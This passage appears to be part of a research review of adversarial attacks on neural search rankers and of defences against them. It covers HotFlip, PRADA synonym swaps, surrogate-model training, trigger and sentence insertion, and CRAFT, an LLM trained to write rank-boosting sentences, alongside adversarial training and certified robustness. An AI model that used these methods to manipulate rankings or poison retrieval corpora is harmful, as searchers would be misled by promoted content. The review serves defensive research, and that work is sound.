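| ClueWeb09, 5 tokens | Promotion | 0.81 | 0.63 |

On average, adding three well-chosen tokens moved a passage from the bottom half of the list into the top three, or from the top half to rank 94 or below. Three random tokens moved documents less, so the large shifts aren't just the result of adding text. Wang and colleagues suggest that because passages are shorter than web pages, each added token has more weight, and so the passages moved further.

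On ClueWeb09, a fixed list of tokens used for all queries demoted pages almost as well as tokens chosen for each query, but was clearly worse at promoting them. One likely reason is that a document gains from words that match the query, and a fixed list can't match every query. On MS MARCO, however, the fixed list promoted passages very effectively, with a shift of 0.89.

A single token moved ClueWeb09 pages by 46 places on average. After the first five tokens, each extra one added less. Seven tokens produced more than 90 per cent of the largest possible shift, and 20 nearly all of it. The number of tokens affected promotion and demotion in much the same way.

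Wang and colleagues also compared changes at the start, middle and end of a document, at random places, and where the gradient was largest and smallest. Changes at the start had by far the greatest effect. When a page exceeded BERT's 512-token limit, they used only the part that fit, so the model still read the tokens at the end. They suspect that BERT rankers treat the first words of a document as especially good evidence of relevance, but they did not test this.

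### Words that recurred across unrelated queries

Some tokens recur even when they are chosen separately for unrelated queries. Wang and colleagues listed the five tokens that best demoted the top ClueWeb09 page for each of 40 queries, which ranged from "lymphoma in dogs" to "cheap internet". "Acceptable" appears in nearly half of the lists, and "competition" and "rayon" also recur. The tokens' position at the start of the page doesn't fully explain this, because "acceptable" still appeared in seven of the 40 lists when they instead replaced whichever tokens on the page had the largest gradients.

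Adding the five most frequent words from the per-query lists to every top-ranked page lowered it by 83 places on average. The tokens from the all-query search lowered it by 79, so that search hadn't found the most damaging set.

About half of the tokens that promoted documents were words from the query. Among the rest, "tornadoes" and "hurricane" recurred across many queries. The all-query search found "tornadoes", "earthquakes", "childbirth", "Wikipedia" and a misspelling of "Hinduism". In both collections, promoting words tended to concern nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine. The recurring words were neither common in the collection nor strongly associated with its relevance labels. Wang and colleagues did not establish why these words recurred, but *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) shows that retrievers can learn from their training data to favour certain features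 regardless of the query.

In this experiment, disaster words raised documents for queries about other things, but not necessarily because of their emotional tone. The same search also found "Wikipedia", which has no such tone, and "childbirth", which has little in common with an earthquake except that people care about both. The demoting words don't fit a pattern of tone either. "Acceptable" and "satisfactory" are mildly positive, but "unacceptable" is also on one of the 40 lists.

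The search selected tokens only for their effect on the score and added them in groups, so the effect of "tornadoes" alone is unknown. Isolating the effect of emotional tone would require pairs of words that match in topic, frequency and grammar but differ in emotional strength, such as a frightening and a neutral word for the same storm. Each word in a pair would need to appear at the same position in the same documents. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison. They also tested only BERT, so other rankers may respond to different words.

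Such a list is easy to misread, as attacks on other kinds of model show. Wallace and colleagues put single words in front of sentences to fool models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, "sad" cut one model's accuracy from 89.5 to 1.5 per cent, "scared" cut it to 1.1 and "championship" to 0.8. Negative emotion therefore can't explain all three results, though someone who saw only the first two might think it did. Wallace and colleagues connect the strongest words to known biases in the training data.

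*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closer to measuring tone. It studies reward models, which rate chatbots' answers, and compares the scores they give individual tokens with word lists that psychologists use to measure sentiment. Positive words scored higher, but the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", so a positive word was also a better answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of emotional words unrelated to the query.

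### One word from the query's topic

In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) choose the word based on the query rather than searching the vocabulary for words the model responds to. They average the vectors of the query's words and pick the vocabulary word whose vector is closest in direction to that average. They call this word the query centre, and it needn't appear in the query. If a two-word query has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), so a word at (0.6, 0.7) is a better match than one at (0.9, 0.2).

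Karmakar and colleagues tested three ways to use this word. The first adds it at the start of the document, and the second puts it in place of the most similar word in the document. Neither needs access to the model. The third uses the gradient to find the 20 most influential positions, tries the word at each, and keeps the version with the highest score. They compared these methods with *PRADA*, which they gave the same access to the model's parameters. The table gives the results for BM25's top 100 passages for the 2019 TREC queries, leaving out passages that already ranked in the top ten.

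| Attack | Success, BERT | Places gained, BERT | Success, T5 | Places gained, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query centre at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| Query centre replaces a similar word | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% | 7.5 |
| Query centre at the best of 20 positions | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% | 11.8 |
| *PRADA* | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% | 11.6 |

The best one-word method succeeded almost as often as *PRADA* while changing far less text. With BERT, it altered 1.5 per cent of tokens, compared with 12.3 per cent for *PRADA*, and its semantic similarity was 0.97 rather than 0.87. On the 2020 queries, its success rate was 87.1 per cent for BERT and 59.5 per cent for T5.

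Any rise counts as a success here, and Karmakar and colleagues did not include a random word as a baseline. The missing baseline matters most for the word added at the start. In the *ABNIRML* tests, adding sentences that did not answer the query tended to raise scores, so some of the 57 per cent might have risen with almost any added word. The query centre is also on topic, so the attack is closer to keyword stuffing with a single word than to inserting an irrelevant one. A filter that looks for heavy repetition would miss it.

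The average gain of 13 places is far smaller than the 46 places that one token moved a page in Wang and colleagues' work. The figures aren't exactly comparable because the documents and training differed. Still, Wang and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the most effective token, whereas Karmakar and colleagues fixed the word and searched only for the position. Karmakar and colleagues' results also qualify the advice to attack the start of a document. With BERT, trying 20 positions succeeded far more often than always using the start, so the best position varies from passage to passage.

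Passages between about ranks 40 and 80 were the easiest to promote. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's meaning for one word to help. Most users still won't see a passage that rises from rank 60 to rank 47. But if a system sends only the top 50 to a further reranker, the passage is now included, and the reranker could move it higher.

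### Newer models and larger budgets

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) set a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if it made a passage that TREC's assessors had graded 0 rank first. HotFlip succeeded in 97.9 per cent of attempts against a reranker made from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model released in 2025, and took about 62 editing steps on average. HotFlip always succeeded against a BERT-based dense retriever, in about 16 steps.

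The attacker didn't need the gradient to succeed. Tamber and colleagues also tried simple edits, such as misspelling, deleting, duplicating or swapping words, and kept the versions that scored highest. This worked in 94.2 per cent of attempts against the Qwen reranker and took about 122 steps. Using a language model to suggest replacements worked in 93.8 per cent of attempts, took about 88 steps and produced more natural text.

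These edits are much heavier than inserting one word. The searches could run for up to 512 steps, and after 60 token swaps a short passage may have little of its original text left. Tamber and colleagues chose the 512-step limit because smaller limits made models look misleadingly robust, and they recommend comparing how many edits each model withstands. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which uses the method to write whole passages, found that it was less effective against more recent retrievers.

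## Attacks by people who can see only the rankings (from 2022)

HotFlip needs the model's gradient, and Raval and Verma's word replacement needs its scores. Someone who wants to promote a page on a search engine usually has neither, but can enter queries and see the order of the results. *PRADA* calls an attack under these conditions decision-based. The attacker can train a surrogate model on the rankings and compute that model's gradients, or edit the page, search again and see whether its rank has changed.

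### Training a surrogate

A useful surrogate puts documents in nearly the same order as the hidden ranker. To train one, *PRADA* sends the target a set of queries and records its order for 100 documents per query. It treats the first document as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, and trains a BERT ranker to reduce

loss = max(0, 1 − f(q, first) + f(q, other))

where f is the surrogate's score. If the first document scores 2.0 and another scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the first document leads by at least 1. On MS MARCO passages, the surrogate's mean reciprocal rank was 0.331 and the target's 0.344. Nobody had to judge any documents by hand.

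Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, used more of each list. They trained a BERT surrogate to imitate MiniLM, a small cross-encoder that anyone can download. The training data were pairs of passages, labelled by which of the two MiniLM had ranked higher. The top 25 passages and four lower ones gave about 400 pairs per query, or 2.7 million in total. On the 2019 TREC queries, the surrogate shared 77.0 per cent of its top ten passages with MiniLM. This was about as close as anyone could expect, since two copies of their own model, trained identically except for the random seed, shared 75.3 per cent. The surrogate had first learned to rank from Natural Questions. Without that earlier training, the overlap with MiniLM was 72.3 per cent.

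### Replacing words with synonyms

*PRADA* uses its surrogate to decide which words to replace, and the target to check each replacement:

1. It computes the gradient at every token of the document on the surrogate and keeps the tokens where the gradient is largest, up to 50 in a web document and 20 in a passage.
2. It moves those tokens' vectors in three small steps, in the direction that should lift the document above the others in the list. The new vectors usually don't belong to any real word.
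3. For each word, it lists synonyms and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the moved vector.
4. It puts that synonym into the document, looks up the document's new rank in the target, and keeps the change only if the document has risen.

The main test used a BERT cross-encoder as the target. For each of 200 queries, the attack tried to promote nine documents from ranks 11 to 100. It raised 96.7 per cent of web documents by at least one place while changing 4.0 per cent of their words. For passages, it raised 91.4 per cent while changing 7.8 per cent of the words.

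This is less impressive for web documents, because replacing the first 50 words with random ones raised 65.9 per cent of them in the rankings. Random words at the start of passages raised only 9.3 per cent, so the choice of words clearly mattered there.

The surrogate contributed less than the attack's design suggests. When the researchers moved the vectors at random in step 2, 94.7 per cent of web documents still rose in the rankings, and when they picked the words at random in step 1, 86.1 per cent did. Giving the attack the target's own gradient raised the rate only to 96.8 per cent. Most of the success therefore came from step 4, in which the attack tries synonyms on the real target and discards those that don't help.

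Three people judged 85 per cent of the attacked documents to be unaltered, compared with 88 per cent of the originals and 6 per cent of documents stuffed with query words. They were less sure that the meaning had survived, rating its preservation at 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some replacements are odd. In a later test, the attack changed "health care provider" to "health care purveyor" and "minerals" to "metallurgical" in a passage about prenatal vitamins, and the passage rose from 91st to 49th.

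### Adding a trigger or a sentence

Liu, Kang and colleagues left the passage alone and put a short string of words, which they call a trigger, in front of it. A language model proposes the trigger one token at a time, and the surrogate's gradient shifts the proposals towards words that would help the passage beat the top-ranked one. Beam search then keeps the strings with the highest value of

relevance + λ₁ × log(probability of the wording) + λ₂ × fit with the passage

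The first term is the relevance score, which comes from the surrogate. The second term favours wording that is likely under the language model, and the third favours triggers that could plausibly appear next to the passage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. Nearly 98 per cent of passages ranked between 995 and 1,000 rose, and nearly 40 per cent entered the top 100.

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the sentences already in the document. It turns a sentence into a vector and moves it towards the vector of an "anchor", which can be the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. Each step follows the gradient of the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

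Suppose the sentence's vector is (1, 0) and the anchor's is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, the sentence's vector moves to (1, 0.08) and the similarity rises to about 0.66. The real method also caps the change in each entry, so that the sentence keeps some of its old meaning.

A second component turns the moved vector back into text. It drafts a sentence, computes the draft's vector and revises the draft to bring that vector closer to the moved one. After 25 rounds, the method tries the resulting sentences at every position in the document. It chooses between them by a score that gives equal weight to the sentence's fit with its surroundings and the new document's relevance according to a helper ranker. The helper can be a surrogate trained on the target's rankings or a public model trained without them.

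For the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", the trigger attack put "no, if anyone could even take preca" in front of the passage. *EMPRA* added a sentence that begins "During pregnancy, anyone can take a prenatal vitamin". Each addition moved the passage from 91st to first. *EMPRA*'s sentence answers the query, correctly or not, so a ranker that moves the passage up because of it is responding to relevant text.

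### What the surrogate is worth

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues used 1,000 MS MARCO queries to compare these attacks on MiniLM. For each query, they tried to promote five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five at ranks 996 to 1,000. The last two columns of the table cover the passages from ranks 51 to 100. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so natural writing tends to score low. The original passages had a perplexity of 37.3.

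| Attack | Helper or surrogate learned from | Ranks 51–100 to top 10 | Ranks 996–1,000 to top 10 | Places gained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query pasted at the start | none | 86.9% | 47.8% | 70.3 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 told to rewrite the passage | none | 65.0% | 28.7% | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| Synonyms | Target's rankings, 6,837 queries | 3.5% | 0.0% | 23.2 | 94.4 |
| Synonyms | Natural Questions | 1.9% | 0.0% | 19.1 | 91.5 |
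| Trigger | Target's rankings, 6,837 queries | 30.6% | 6.2% | 41.9 | 50.9 |
| Trigger | Natural Questions | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.0 | 46.8 |
| Moved sentences | Target's rankings, 6,837 queries | 95.6% | 64.9% | 72.5 | 34.4 |
| Moved sentences | Target's rankings, 200 queries | 83.1% | 47.5% | 68.6 | 35.4 |
| Moved sentences | Natural Questions | 74.3% | 35.1% | 66.2 | 36.3 |

Pasting the query in front of the passage needs no model or skill, yet only attacks with a surrogate trained on the target's rankings for thousands of queries put more passages in the top ten. These included the moved sentences and IDEM, which has a language model write 500 sentences linking the query to the passage and inserts the best one. IDEM moved 87.4 per cent of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, and 54.3 per cent of those from the bottom of the list. Wang and colleagues' token search beat the pasted query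 only for passages from the bottom of the list, with 61.5 per cent. For an attacker who cannot collect that many rankings, the main advantage of the moved sentences over the pasted query is that they are harder to notice. A filter can look for an exact copy of the query, although a legitimate page of frequently asked questions may also contain one.

The synonym attack looks far weaker here than it did with a 91.4 per cent success rate, because that rate counted any rise in rank as a success. Synonyms moved many passages up slightly but almost none into the top ten.

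The trigger attack depends most on its surrogate. With one trained on Natural Questions, only 51.1 per cent of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 rose, about as many as if the triggers had moved passages up or down at random. Wang and colleagues' token search, run on the same two surrogates, put 81.3 and 43.4 per cent of these passages in the top ten.

The human check in this study is weak evidence. Two people looked at 32 documents per method. They judged 59 per cent of the documents with moved sentences to be unmanipulated, but only 50 per cent of the originals, so they could not recognise untouched text. Their fluency ratings for these documents agreed no better than chance.

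### A language model that learns from rankings

Those attacks search for new text for each document. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to write sentences that raise a document's ranking, a method called CRAFT.

They began by collecting examples. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, read the query, the passage to promote and the five top-ranked passages, then wrote several sentences. Each sentence had to contain at least five key terms related to the query without including the query or answering it directly. The researchers inserted each sentence at different positions in the passage and had MiniLM rank the resulting passages. If none reached the top ten, they gave Qwen its best attempts so far and had it write new ones, for up to five rounds.

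The start of the passage was the best place for 3,134 of the 5,000 passages initially ranked between 51 and 100.

The researchers then trained two other language models on the most successful sentences from 800 queries. A final stage used pairs of sentences for the same passage. One sentence, s⁺, had lifted the passage into the top ten, and the other, s⁻, had come closest without getting there. Training reduced

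loss = −log σ(β × [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

where π(s) is the probability that the model writes sentence s, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the successful sentence than the near miss. For the better of the two models, made from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, this stage raised the share of MS MARCO passages from ranks 51 to 100 that reached the top ten from 25.6 to 44.5 per cent. For passages from the bottom of the list, the share rose from 9.2 to 22.2 per cent. The average gains after this stage were 60 and 941 places.

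In one example, the query is about how to fill out an income tax return, and the passage covers employees' business expenses. CRAFT added an opening sentence about how the process "involves carefully reviewing each section for accuracy", and the passage rose from 72nd to fourth. The added sentence is on topic and reads well, but it contains almost no useful information for the searcher.

The added sentences averaged about 20 tokens. Documents containing them had a perplexity of 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the originals. A classifier trained to spot malformed English scored both versions at 0.8. These automatic measures can't show whether a reader would find an added sentence out of place.

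On the full set of 200 TREC queries from 2019, CRAFT lifted 79.5 per cent of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, and the moved-sentence attack lifted 78.7 per cent. The gap was wider for passages from the bottom of the list, at 56.9 per cent for CRAFT and 44.2 per cent for the moved-sentence attack. Both attacks had lower figures on MS MARCO, partly because the first stage had found no sentence good enough to train on for 125 of the 200 test queries.

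CRAFT's lead may be partly due to better access, since it learned from the target's own rankings. In this comparison, the trigger attack moved 3.6 per cent of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. That is close to the 2.7 per cent it achieved in the earlier test with a surrogate that had never seen the target's rankings, and far below the 30.6 per cent it achieved with one that had.

### Transfer to other rerankers

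An attack transfers if a document edited to fool one ranker also fools another. *PRADA* reports success rates of 96.1 and 95.7 per cent against Conv-KNRM and Duet, two rankers that work quite differently from its BERT surrogate. But the attack checked every synonym on the new target, so these figures show only that the attack can work when the surrogate doesn't resemble the target, not that the edited documents transfer.

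A harder test is to move the finished documents to a ranker that the attacker has never queried. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues did this with their best surrogate. Of the passages first chosen from ranks 51 to 100, 92.2 per cent reached the top ten on a cross-encoder built on ELECTRA and 89.6 per cent on one built on DistilRoBERTa, compared with 95.6 per cent on MiniLM. All three cross-encoders were trained to rank on MS MARCO, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

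The tests of CRAFT included more varied models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, a dense retriever used here to rerank, and RankZephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters that orders passages from a listwise prompt. The table gives the share of passages that reached the top ten, grouped by their original rank in MiniLM.

| Reranker | MS MARCO, 51–100 | MS MARCO, 996–1,000 | TREC 2019, 51–100 | TREC 2019, 996–1,000 |
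|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 17.0% | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 23.5% | 72.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 4.6% | 53.7% | 26.5% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 5.6% | 41.1% | 23.5% |

CRAFT lost little of its effect when moved to another cross-encoder, but about half or more when moved to the language model, RankZephyr. Even so, RankZephyr placed almost a quarter of the TREC passages from the bottom of MiniLM's list, each with one sentence added, in its top ten. Synonyms and triggers hardly worked on RankZephyr, with at most 1.1 per cent of passages reaching the top ten on either set of queries.

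### How realistic the setting is

The attacks need different amounts of access. Liu, Kang and colleagues drew their training pairs from rankings for 6,980 queries, then relied mostly on the surrogate. The moved-sentence attack needs the top-ranked document for each query it targets and any rankings the attacker collects to train a helper model. A patient attacker could run thousands of searches unless the search engine limits them.

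Testing an edited page is much slower because the attacker must publish the new version and wait for the search engine to index it again. The synonym attack makes up to 50 such tests per web document. If indexing took a day each time, promoting one page for one query could take 50 days.

CRAFT needs even more feedback. Its first stage used 10,000 query-passage pairs and tried several sentences at several positions in each. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues say the trained model needs no further access to the target, but in their published procedure the ranker scores every candidate sentence before the attack picks one. A real attacker can't edit other people's pages to collect training data. They would more likely use a downloaded ranker to train the model and select sentences, then hope the attack worked on other rankers, so the transfer results are a better guide to the risk.

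The researchers ran these experiments on models they operated themselves. *PRADA* leaves an attack on a real search engine to future work, and neither of the later papers by Bigdeli and colleagues tests one. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* reports a successful black-box attack on a major e-commerce platform, but it altered images, not text.

A deployed engine would also be harder to attack. In these tests, MiniLM reranked 1,000 passages per query. If an engine reranks fewer, a passage near the bottom would first have to move up the retriever's list to reach the reranker, and the attacker might not be able to see its rank at all.

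Some of the promoted passages may also have been reasonable answers already, because the researchers chose them by rank without asking assessors how relevant they were. In both studies by Bigdeli and colleagues, the passages came from BM25's top 1,000 for the query, so they normally shared at least one word with it. Those that MiniLM then ranked 51st to 100th were often on a related subject.

Passages from the bottom of the list are a better test of whether an attack can promote something useless. For a query about the length of a day on Venus, one such passage gave the average number of days that US offices take to process disability hearings. CRAFT added a sentence about Venus, but the passage did not reach the top 50. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues had a language model sort 100 such failures by cause, and it attributed 67 to a mismatch of topic. Among 100 failures with passages from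 ranks 51 to 100, the most common cause, in 40 cases, was that the added sentence only repeated what the passage already said.

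## Training rankers to resist and proving limits on rank changes (from 2022)

Developers can defend a ranker with adversarial training, in which they alter some training documents as an attacker would and the ranker learns not to reward the changes. This makes familiar attacks fail more often, but it can't guarantee that the ranker will resist attacks the developers never tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the result.

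### How altered documents enter the training

The simplest defences change only the training documents and still train the ranker in the usual way, to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Data augmentation adds copies of documents with random synonyms swapped in, while plain adversarial training adds documents that a real attack has altered.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, changed the loss as well:

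loss = λ × L_clean + (1 − λ) × L_attack

L_clean is the ordinary ranking loss on unaltered documents. To compute L_attack, the model ranks the same list twice, once unaltered and once with some documents attacked. L_attack grows with the difference between the two rankings. It needs no relevance labels, because the model's own ranking of the unaltered list is the target.

Ordinary training corrects misranked documents, while L_attack deals with correctly ranked documents that a few synonyms could move. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. In the paper's tests, a very high λ made the ranker much less robust for little gain on clean documents, and a very low λ made it much worse on clean documents for little gain in robustness.

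The researchers tried three measures of the difference between the rankings. One of them, KL divergence, compares how the scores are distributed over the list. It may hardly change when a document jumps from last place to first and the others each drop one place, although a searcher would see a different top result. ListNet, which compares the order of the whole list, penalises the jump more.

They used *PRADA*'s synonym attack to alter documents for 100,000 training queries, then tested the rankers against the same attack on 1,000 other MS MARCO queries. The table gives the results for BERT, with mean reciprocal rank calculated over the top ten.

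| Training | Mean reciprocal rank, clean | Mean reciprocal rank, attacked | Attacked documents that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Data augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

Data augmentation and plain adversarial training made the ranker slightly worse on clean documents. Perturbation-invariant adversarial training avoided this drop and made the ranker more resistant to the attack. But the ranker was trained against the same attack used in the test, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues left other attacks to future work.

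A ranker that resists one attack doesn't always resist another. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two adversarially trained BERT rankers against four attacks. One ranker was trained on small changes to its token vectors, and the other on documents altered by the trigger attack. The table gives top-10 attack success rates on the 2019 TREC queries, presumably the share of attacked documents that entered the top ten. "Semantic collisions" are irrelevant texts written to make the model score them as relevant.

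| Ranker | Query stuffing | Semantic collisions | Triggers | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained on vector changes | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on triggers | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

Training on vector changes halved the success rate of synonym attacks but made semantic collisions more successful. Training on triggers barely reduced the success rate of trigger attacks. The percentages are consistent with about 42 trials per attack, so a difference of two or three points may come from a single document. The caption labels the figures as defence success rates, but the text treats them as attack success rates, and only that reading fits its argument.

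### Adversarial training for dense retrievers

Results for dense retrievers are more modest. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that further trained the retriever SimLM with 7,000 generated adversarial documents as wrong answers. The success rate of attacks aimed at first place fell by a relative 7.9 per cent on average, so a rate of 50 per cent would become about 46 per cent. Average nDCG over the top ten rose by 0.002.

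*RAGuard* (2026) trains a small retriever on triples of a query, a genuine passage and a harmful rewrite of that passage. The loss penalises the model unless the genuine passage outscores the rewrite by at least 0.2. The paper warns that the retriever may partly memorise which passages answer the training queries and be less reliable on new queries.

Adversarial training can also lower scores on clean queries in some datasets without lowering the average. Tamber and colleagues measured dense retrievers on 12 datasets after several kinds of adversarial training. The baseline without adversarial training averaged 57.0 out of 100, and the strongest HotFlip training lowered this to 56.3. The strongest training on vector changes raised the average slightly to 57.3, but the score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Gains on other datasets offset this drop, including a rise from 31.3 to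 35.8 on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change.

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether larger models or more data would remove the trade-off between robustness and performance on ordinary queries. They trained BERT retrievers with half a million to more than 80 million parameters. Of the four training methods they compared, adversarial training gave the best robustness but performed poorly on ordinary queries. Extra data helped robustness more, while extra parameters helped ordinary performance more, so improving both takes a lot more of each. They estimate that a 10 per cent gain in both for a retriever with 7 billion parameters would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. This estimate is rough because the largest model it was based on was about 80 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter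 retriever.

Their cheaper remedy, Pareto training, adjusts the balance during training. Here ω is the weight on the robustness loss, L_robust, and 1 − ω is the weight on the clean loss. After each step,

new ω = ω − 0.1 × (L_clean / L_robust − 1/ω₀)

where ω₀ is the starting weight, and the method keeps ω between 0 and 1. If ω and ω₀ are both 0.5, the target ratio of the losses is 2. If L_clean is 1.0 and L_robust is 0.4, the ratio is 2.5, so ω falls to 0.45 and the next step gives clean queries more weight. By their estimate, this made scaling up to 2.5 times as efficient. Their measure compares each relevant passage with 256 random ones, which is easier than separating it from the similar passages a real search returns.

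### The first certificate for rankings

If 20 words in a passage can each take five forms, including the original, the passage has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible versions. That is too many to test, so a guarantee requires a proof.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the first such proof for rankings in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. They call a ranked list "certified top-K robust" if an attacker cannot move any lower-ranked document into the top K by replacing its words with listed synonyms. Their method, CertDR, uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of each document, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and ranks the document by the copies' average score.

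An attacker's replacement has a limited effect on this average. Suppose the attacker changes "big" to "large". The method draws random synonyms for each from a separate set, but the two sets overlap. If they share nine words out of ten, then 90 per cent of the copies of one version could equally have come from the other. With two such replacements, the figure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can therefore rise by at most 0.19. In general,

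largest rise = 1 − (overlap of word 1 × overlap of word 2 × …)

where the product covers every word the attacker may replace. The guarantee holds if the document in place K leads the next one by more than the largest rise possible for any document below it.

Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, which makes the guarantee hard to obtain. Even with an overlap of 0.99 for each word, the score of a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO, could rise by 0.44. With BERT, they could certify the top ten for 9.5 per cent of 200 passage queries and 3.0 per cent of 200 web-document queries. For first place alone, they could certify 14.0 and 15.5 per cent.

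On clean queries, mean reciprocal rank for web documents fell substantially, from 0.443 to 0.364, even with a ranker trained on randomly altered copies. Without that training, it fell to 0.226. Each score estimate also needed 1,000 copies for a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence.

On passage queries with a certified top five, *PRADA* still raised 57.4 per cent of the documents it attacked, compared with 91.4 per cent on all queries without a defence. The certificate allows this because it only guarantees that attacked documents stay out of the top five, so a document can still climb from 80th to 20th. The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, and it no longer holds if the attacker uses even one word from outside that list.

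### The masking bound

Hiding words removes the need for a synonym list. Levine and Feizi (2019) proved the bound for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, using a method that hides most of the pixels at random. A similar method for text scores copies of a d-word document, each with only k random words visible, and averages the scores.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. Some masks hide all of the replaced words, and under these masks the original and the altered document look identical, so they get the same score. Only the remaining masks can change the average. Since each score lies between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most the share of masks that leave a replaced word visible:

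Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

If a mask leaves 10 of 100 words visible and 2 of the 100 have been replaced, the chance that it hides the first replaced word is 90/100. The chance that it also hides the second is 89/99, because 89 of the other 99 words are hidden. The chance that it hides both is therefore (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 0.81, so the average score can change by at most about 0.19.

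If the altered document's average score was 0.50, it can reach at most 0.69. A rival at 0.72 will therefore stay ahead, but one at 0.65 could be overtaken. If the attacker can also edit the rival, the rival's score might fall by 0.19 while the first document's rises by 0.19, so the rival needs a lead of more than 0.38 to be sure of staying ahead.

The table gives the largest possible change in the average score of a 100-word document.

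| Words replaced | 10 words visible | 40 words visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.67 | over 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but gives the model less text. *MaskPure* (2024) gives figures for sorting news items by topic with RanMASK, a masking method. With 40 per cent of the words hidden, accuracy was 96.2 per cent, and more than half of the items were guaranteed to keep the right label after one changed word. With 90 per cent hidden, accuracy fell to 91.1 per cent, but the guarantee for more than half of the items rose to five changed words. Masking probably harms a ranker more, because a hidden word may be the only one that answers the query.

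### RobustMask's claims and its proof

RobustMask, from December 2025, applies masking to rerankers. It replaces hidden words with BERT's own placeholder, which suits a model pretrained to predict hidden words. Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained the ranker on masked passages. They state that the method certifies "over 20% of candidate documents within the top-10 ranking positions" against changes to up to 30 per cent of their content, whatever replacement words the attacker uses.

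RobustMask lost less accuracy than CertDR. On MS MARCO, the original ranker had a mean reciprocal rank of 34.3 out of 100. RobustMask scored 34.0 with 30 per cent of the words hidden and 34.1 with 60 per cent hidden, while CertDR scored 31.9. On the 2019 TREC queries, RobustMask raised nDCG slightly, from 71.2 to 71.7 with 30 per cent hidden and 71.5 with 60 per cent hidden, but lowered mean reciprocal rank from 85.7 to 84.5 and 83.6 respectively.

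Liu, Chen and colleagues say their method needs little computation but report no running times. They computed each score by averaging over 50, 100 or 200 masked copies and found little difference in accuracy. Reranking 100 passages with 50 copies each takes 5,000 model runs instead of 100. Placeholders don't shorten the text, so each run takes about as long as before. Parallel hardware can reduce the wait, but not the total computation. Checking the guarantee takes even more copies.

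The printed proof, however, does not support the guarantee. It limits the rise in a document's score to α × β × Δ, where Δ is the share of masks that leave a replaced word visible and β is the altered document's average score under those masks. The factor α is the probability of drawing any one mask, but Δ already includes the probability of all those masks, so the formula counts probability twice.

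For a 100-word passage with 10 words visible, α is about one in 17 trillion. By the printed formula, replacing all 100 words would raise the score by less than one ten-trillionth. This can't be right, since an attacker who replaces every word could turn an irrelevant passage into a perfect answer.

Without α, the limit is β × Δ, which is valid if β is the highest value any attack could achieve. RobustMask instead estimates β by sampling random positions and masks, but a real attacker would choose words that make β as high as possible. Setting β to 1 is safe and gives the bound of Levine and Feizi.

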